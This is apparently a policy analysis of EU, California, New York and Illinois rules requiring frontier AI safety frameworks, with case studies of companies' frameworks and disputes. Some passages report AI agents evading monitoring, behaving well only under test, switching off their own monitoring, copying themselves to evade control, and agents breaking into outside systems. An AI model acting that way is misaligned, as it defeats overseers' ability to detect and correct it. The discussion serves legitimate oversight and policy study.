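There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the model may have learned to behave well only when it recognises a test. The Code requires the company to describe such limitations in its Model Report, and gives the example of training that makes later bad behaviour harder to find. Second, if the true rate were one in 500 and customers ran a million such tasks a day, the model would evade monitoring about 2,000 times a day.

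The company *picks a qualified outside evaluator*, who finds three more evasions in tasks lasting several hours. The company must report whether and how this finding influenced its decision, but *it decides how much weight to give the finding*. It concludes that the second monitor would catch such cases, *accepts the remaining risk* and *releases the model* to vetted customers. The AI Office receives the Model Report that day.

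A supporter of the Code would point out that the company stopped a planned release because of limits it had written down before it saw the results. The AI Office can read the justification for the two-point margin and challenge it. If the company later relaxes a limit, it has to record the change and the reason. This makes a careless decision easier to spot, though mostly after the model is already on sale.

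### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Open Hippo, Dweve, AI Studio Delta |
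| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers |

The safety chapter matters only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of its coverage. The important missing signatories are Meta and the Chinese developers. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025).

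A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the law firm UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks for non-signatories. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Code is also likely to influence how officials judge the alternatives. But a non-signatory has more room to argue about which risks it must assess, since only the Code includes loss of control in a compulsory list of risks to assess.

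### What the Code adds, and what it lacks

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, wrote in AI Frontiers that when the Code came out, no company's own framework fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. He also considers risk estimation a major advance, because companies had mostly tested whether a model could do something dangerous without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be.

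The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reaches a similar view. It notes that assessments of leading developers had found almost no defined limits for acceptable risk, so companies could decide how much risk to accept just before a release, under commercial pressure. The Code lets companies choose their own limits but requires them to do so in advance. This is an improvement if a company takes the exercise seriously, but one that wants to release its model anyway can still set a generous limit from the start.

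Papadatos would prefer regulators to set the limits, as they do in aviation, where the US authority allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to set such a number for every AI risk.

The drafters also gave up key performance indicators, measurable targets for each commitment that would have made compliance easier to check. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none, stated that none should be expected in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The final Code has ten commitments on systemic risk, down from 16 in that draft, but this does not prove that the duties became weaker, since one commitment can contain many measures. The loss of fixed targets matters more, because officials now have to argue about whether a test or safeguard was "appropriate".

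Outsiders can check even less, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Papadatos counts these summaries among the Code's gains, but CSET criticises the condition for limiting public scrutiny, and the text supports CSET's reading. The Code's protection for whistleblowers is also weak. It mentions not retaliating against them only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though separate EU law on whistleblowers may still apply.

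### Guidance and questions since the Code came out

The July 2025 text was still current in September 2026, and officials have mostly developed it through guidance. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which typically let a developer accept a risk because other models on the market already pose it. Developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and if they meet strict evidence requirements, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without these limits, one careless release could give every competitor an excuse to lower its standards.

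The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for in 2025.

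In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how developers should divide responsibility for risk. It focuses mainly on the measure that separates overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the process works. A developer can satisfy this measure partly by assigning monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. In the coding-agent example, the person in charge of assessing the risk would then have no product to launch.

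The AI Office's first hard cases are the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies told the Commission about them before the news became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring, although some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

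Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

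The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, a developer should disclose in its Model Report, for example, that people can no longer easily read a model's chain of thought. When overseers can't easily read a model's reasoning, they have one less way to notice that it is evading them.

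## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois also require frontier developers to write a safety framework, but they give developers more freedom than the EU Code does to decide what goes in it. California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied much of its wording.

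### Who has to comply with SB 53

SB 53 defines two categories of developer, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only large developers must write a safety framework, publish the results of their risk assessments and send summaries about internal use to the state. The penalty clause also names only large developers.

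Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and would not need a framework. If its sales reached $600 million in 2027, it would need one from 2028. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies that are behind the frontier, and it conceded in the law's findings that such companies might need regulation later. But the exemption also covers companies like this start-up, which has low sales but enough funding to train a very large model.

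### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, so this definition largely determines what the law covers. Besides the harm threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident), the risk must be foreseeable and material. It must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, and it counts only if the model does one of three things:

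- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes three kinds of risk:

- information that people can already find in substantially similar form somewhere other than an AI model
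- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially

These exclusions do little to weaken the clause on evading control. The first concerns only information. The third would not usually exempt an AI agent, which combines a model with other software, because the model normally makes the agent's decisions and so contributes materially to any harm. The federal exclusion could matter more, for example if a government agency lost control of a model it was using lawfully.

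The harm threshold is a bigger limit. An agent that copies itself to rented servers and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it is clearly evading control, but this is part of a catastrophic risk only if the developer could foresee harm on the required scale. A hundred separate incidents costing $50 million each would total $5 billion, yet none would reach the threshold. Falls in share prices don't count either, so an incident that destroyed $200 million of property and cut a company's market value by $20 billion would count as $200 million of damage.

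However, the definition describes a risk, so a developer has to consider evasion before anyone has been hurt. It also covers development and storage, which come before any release.

### What developers must write and report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The statute lists ten topics that the framework has to address, including industry standards, internal governance and the response to incidents. Four of the topics have the most to do with loss of control:

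- how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and checks whether a model has reached them
- how it applies mitigations based on the results
- how it reviews the results and the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight

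The last topic is the only one that mentions a model escaping oversight. For released models, the statute doesn't require a separate threshold for evading control, so a developer might set detailed thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but write little about evasion. The thresholds cover only capabilities, and unlike the EU Code, SB 53 doesn't direct developers to examine a model's tendencies.

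The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a smaller frontier developer, the report can be little more than a product sheet with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include this in the model card it would probably publish anyway. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

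Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, and does not need the office's approval. The summaries are confidential.

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports. Most of the events that count as critical safety incidents involve actual harm to people or property, so the law requires developers to plan for many events they would not have to report.

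### Who can blow the whistle

Whistleblowers matter because much of the evidence about a model never leaves the company. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

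Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a product engineer, who isn't in this group, notices that a coding agent has been switching off its own monitoring. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of SB 53, such as a failure to follow the framework. If the situation is dangerous but the company has followed its framework, she has much less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

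### How New York differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, which she signed into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53. The new version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

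The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so a company might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation was complete, an argument that New York's wording makes difficult.

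New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company's main owners and its contacts for officials, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The statement doesn't cover model safety and the office doesn't approve models, so this is not a licensing system. Registered developers pay for the office, which gives New York a source of money for staff who work on frontier AI.

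That office has more influence than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs its agreement to send internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The office can also make rules to implement the Act, and may consider requiring further reports or publications. The Act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach. This gives officials firmer grounds to ask for a better framework when they receive a vague one.

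The New York law is narrower in two ways. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and it has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on other laws.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that it goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise follows the same model, with New York's 72-hour reports and registration and California's whistleblower protection. Registration begins on 1 January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

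The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

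The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to make a redacted copy public, along with a summary. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted copy.

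This text is consistent with METR's reading that the audit checks procedures and not whether models are safe. But auditors may be able to look at safety too, because the part of the Act they must check compliance with also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has published a claim that its model is unlikely to evade monitoring, an auditor can't properly check that claim without looking at the test results. It is unclear how far auditors will go, because the Act refers them to generally accepted auditing standards, and there is little established practice for auditing such claims.

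| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic | Describes the developer's approach |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
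| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to people | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every 2 years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework for all of them and follow the shortest deadlines. New York's and Illinois's deadlines may therefore determine how quickly it reports, and an Illinois audit will examine much the same framework that California requires.

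### California's two laws on auditors

According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. In September 2026, the state enacted two laws about the auditors themselves.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors apply, what qualifications they need, and when they can lose the designation. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these auditors. If someone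 sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or carry out the audits the law covers. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take an audit if a financial or personal tie would impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

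Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The law could help create a profession of AI risk assessors, which barely exists now, but developers don't have to hire the people California certifies. Illinois will require audits, but these will check whether developers comply with the law rather than assess the risk. The first Illinois audits will begin a year before California's deadline for opening its registry.

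### "Trust but verify"

California's approach comes largely from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group of academics and policy experts published in June 2025. Newsom had asked for expert advice after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill. The working group recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they handle severe risks and outsiders can check those disclosures.

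The argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators lack evidence about which safeguards work, because most of the relevant test results and incidents are known only to the developers. If a law sets a technical standard too early, companies may work towards a test that measures the wrong thing. Disclosure lets officials compare companies' practices and see which ones fail, while incident reports and whistleblowers provide a check on the companies' own accounts. Legislators can then use this evidence to write stricter rules.

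SB 53 includes several steps for turning disclosures into new rules. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology also reviews the law's definitions each year, which is meant to keep the law up to date with the technology. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists this review among the law's main benefits.

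The argument is good for a young science, but it may depend on better evidence than companies' reports provide. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", yet the law prescribes no common test or format. One company might report that its model evaded monitoring in 2% of coding tasks, while another reports only that it judged the risk low. Officials couldn't tell from these reports which model was safer.

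Much of the evidence will also stay out of public view. The state's yearly reports must be anonymous and aggregated, and so few developers are above the threshold that officials may be able to publish little without revealing which company they mean. The attorney general and the emergency office may share individual incident reports with the legislature, so lawmakers can learn more than the public. Independent researchers have no right to see these reports, though they could often judge the technical details better than lawmakers or the public.

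SB 53's provisions for verification are weaker still. After the audit requirement was removed, large developers had to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum. Published audits required by Illinois will provide some of the missing verification from 2028. California's attorney general will be able to read them, and an auditor's finding that a company ignored its framework would be an obvious reason to investigate it under SB 53.

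### Does SB 53 require a developer to reduce a risk?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, objects that SB 53 doesn't require developers to mitigate the risks they find. If this is right, a company could discover that its model tends to evade control, publish a summary of the finding and release the model anyway.

The statute gives the group a good deal of support. It sets no maximum level of risk and imposes no general duty to take reasonable care or to hold back a dangerous model. The legislature's findings state that the aim is more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". By contrast, the EU Code tells developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria.

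Other parts of SB 53 count against the objection. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document with no mitigation plan would arguably not qualify. Because the developer must comply with its framework, any mitigation promised in it becomes a legal duty.

That promise is harder to evade quietly because a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it has implemented its framework or whether it has complied with it. For example, a developer that skips a safeguard can't lawfully claim to have applied it.

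Suppose a large developer finds that its model evades monitoring in 3% of test tasks. The legal result under SB 53 would depend on what the company had promised, as the table shows.

| Promise in the framework | What the company does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No release above 1% | Releases the model at 3% | Breach of its own framework |
| No release above 1% | Releases the model at 3% and claims to have met the limit | Breach of its own framework, and a false statement |
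| No release above 1% | First raises the limit to 5%, then releases the model and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | No breach |
| Senior managers will weigh the test results | Managers weigh the results and release the model at 3% | No breach |

The objection fails in the first two cases, because the law turns the company's promise into a requirement to reduce the risk or delay the release, but it holds in the last two. In the third case, the change would at least be visible, and a company that loosened a limit just before a release would have to defend its reasons in public. If it kept advertising the 1% limit in the meantime, it could also be making a misleading statement. The fourth case is harder to deal with, because the company has broken no promise and has nothing to hide. The law may even encourage vague wording, since a precise limit gives the attorney general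 something to enforce.

Another problem is that the ban on misleading statements does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. This is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but an honest mistake may be the most dangerous kind when the risk is loss of control. If a model behaves well only in tests, its developer could sincerely report a low risk, follow every step of its framework and have no legal reason to add another safeguard.

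## Have the laws changed what developers do?

Safety frameworks are weak evidence that the laws changed what developers do, because the leading developers wrote theirs before any law required one. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. Lawmakers then built on this practice. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while the ones that became law "mirror industrial practice". A developer could therefore comply with much of SB 53 by continuing to do what it already did.

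Developers also had other reasons to change. In early 2026 their models became much better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, some companies faced lawsuits over users' deaths, and outside groups were publicly grading their promises. To credit a law with a change, one would want at least some of the following evidence:

- **Timing:** the change comes shortly before a legal deadline or soon after it.
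- **Fit:** the developer adds something that the law requires and that it had previously left out.
- **Comparison:** developers under the law change more than developers outside it.
- **Cost:** the developer gives something up, such as an early release date, that it would probably have kept otherwise.

Evidence of cost is the most convincing, since adding a paragraph to a document is cheap. It is also the hardest to find.

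### The frameworks before SB 53

The best baseline is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It grades the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's version dated from May 2025, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September, all before SB 53 took effect.

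The researchers adapted the 65 grading criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, so Anthropic's overall 34% is the average of its scores in those areas, which were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

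| Area | Median | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The final column shows that a company copying the best existing practice on each criterion would score three times the median.

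Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of risk reduction, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for describing how a safe model should behave, but it gave no measurable test of whether a model meets that description. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but didn't explain how it would do so. Google DeepMind said it was researching approaches and called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory, so it set no limit on acceptable risk for them.

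Other gaps would make a loss of control harder to foresee or prevent. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for risks outside their chosen categories, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company's score could reflect how much it publishes and how well it writes rather than how careful it is. They checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was any good. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, and Papadatos, who co-wrote the study, advised on the EU Code. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but they hardly explain why all twelve scores were low.

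A company can score low without breaking the law, because the study's criteria are more demanding than SB 53. The study does show a mismatch between the frameworks and how the law uses them. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn from frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account. SB 53 and the EU Code treat them as the second kind, but most companies wrote the first kind, full of phrases like "as appropriate". California can fine a company for breaching its own framework, yet it is hard to say what would breach a promise to consider something.

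Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened parts of them without clearly explaining why. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. In September, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to weigh a model's risk against the risks competitors' models already pose.

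Both companies had signed the Code's safety chapter, and they made these revisions just as the EU's duties began. Their lawyers may have wanted fewer promises that a regulator could enforce, though the study doesn't establish that motive. Supporters of the laws would have hoped for the opposite change at that point.

### New content in 2026

In the Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. They graded safety frameworks separately, covering much the same four areas as the SaferAI study.

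| Company | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two columns are based on different methods, so comparing them can't show whether a framework improved. The institute reports that all five companies published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it found too few numerical thresholds, too little independent auditing and unclear authority to stop a release.

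No company in the index had published its first framework because of the new laws. The five in the table already had one, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had not published one. Although Mistral signed the whole EU Code, its lack of a public framework doesn't prove a breach, because the Code mainly requires developers of models with systemic risk to give their frameworks to the AI Office.

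Meta is the best example of a developer adding new content to its safety framework. The earlier version left out loss of control (Papadatos, 2025), but the 2026 replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, has a section on it. Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, a model it launched on 8 April (Fortune, 2026). In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and judged the remaining risk acceptable in all three areas.

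The timing and content of Meta's new provisions both suggest that SB 53 prompted them. The law counts a model that evades control among its catastrophic risks, so a large developer whose framework ignored the subject after 1 January 2026 would have been in a weak position. California's law is a more likely cause than the EU Code, which Meta had refused to sign. Meta says that its protections must keep pace with more capable models, which may be part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers welcomed the new provisions but considered them, like other companies' efforts in this area, "entirely inadequate".

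In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing policy. The framework's name and date strongly suggest that the law prompted it. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the older policy because it was more comprehensive, which suggests that the law required Anthropic to promise less than it had already promised voluntarily.

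Changes in internal use are harder to see. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to internal deployment. It also found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and that this testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The summaries that developers send to California might reveal more, but they are confidential.

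Incident reports are confidential too, and California will not publish its first yearly overview until 2027, so the public doesn't know how many reports developers have filed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what a report must include: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Those details would be enough to count incidents, but probably not to learn how to prevent them. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the 2026 break-ins before the news became public. The EU rules are meant to bring about this kind of disclosure, but both companies might have made it anyway.

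### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released a few days earlier. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes two readings of OpenAI's framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required a model rated High to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. These are safeguards against loss of control, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with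 long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that its tests had found no such autonomy and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. It also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

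OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High to be safe. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but relied on indirect tests to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. Both decisions may have been reasonable. But if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the disputed safeguards.

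California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has led to no publicly known ruling or fine. Nobody knows which reading a court would accept, or whether the law's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith would help OpenAI. Nolan quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called the possible breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

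The complaint does show one effect of the law. Before 2026, a watchdog could only accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. Now it could allege an offence punishable by a fine, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of particular words. The same critics used this approach again in July, after the company's agents broke into outside systems. They told Fortune (2026) that an internal model seemed to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold, at which its framework requires further safeguards before development continues. However, there is no public sign that the pressure in the February case led OpenAI to add the disputed safeguards.

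### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's best-known voluntary promise, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, when SB 53 and the EU's duties were both in force, the company released version 3, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do.

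The old pledge already let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Even so, Stelling and colleagues had given the earlier version 50% for its commitment to halt development, the joint highest score.

Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. Stelling and colleagues mention one argument for flexibility, that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. For example, a company that must stop at a certain threshold has a strong reason to conclude that its new model is just below it. The argument has some merit, but it applies equally to any limit with consequences, including one set by a regulator.

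Anthropic could lawfully drop the pledge because SB 53 does not require developers to pause. It could change its policy as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it had left a binding pledge in place and then ignored it, the attorney general could have sued.

SB 53 may never have made this pledge binding. The law enforces the framework that a developer publishes to comply with it, and Anthropic had a separate framework for that purpose. If only that framework counts, the pledge to pause was always voluntary. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still have applied if Anthropic had advertised the pledge while planning to break it.

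After the change, Anthropic still had to follow its compliance framework and meet SB 53's other duties on disclosure and incident reporting. As a signatory of the EU Code, it also had to stop if a model's risk was unacceptable, and the AI Office allows comparisons with competitors' models only in exceptional circumstances. The Code therefore preserves part of what Anthropic gave up, although Anthropic sets the criteria for unacceptable risk.

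The laws may have affected how Anthropic made the change. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification when they loosened their frameworks in 2025, before SB 53's 30-day rule applied, whereas Anthropic explained its change at length. The rule should produce this kind of difference, but one case can't establish that it did, especially as Anthropic already disclosed more than most of its rivals.

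The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added clauses about competitors in 2025, so the trend began before SB 53 took effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. That interpretation seems right for pledges to pause.

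### How strong is the evidence?

Comparing countries could help separate the effect of the laws from other influences. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell. Among the three Chinese developers, which have no comparable duty at home to publish a framework, one grade stayed the same and two fell. These results are consistent with regulation having a small benefit or none. Eight companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use that have little to do with frontier laws.

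xAI is the hardest case for supporters to explain. It signed the EU Code's safety chapter and METR lists it among the developers that the state laws govern, yet its overall grade fell from D to F. The reviewers found that nothing in its framework connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. If they are right, xAI could comply with its framework and still release a model that had crossed every threshold in it.

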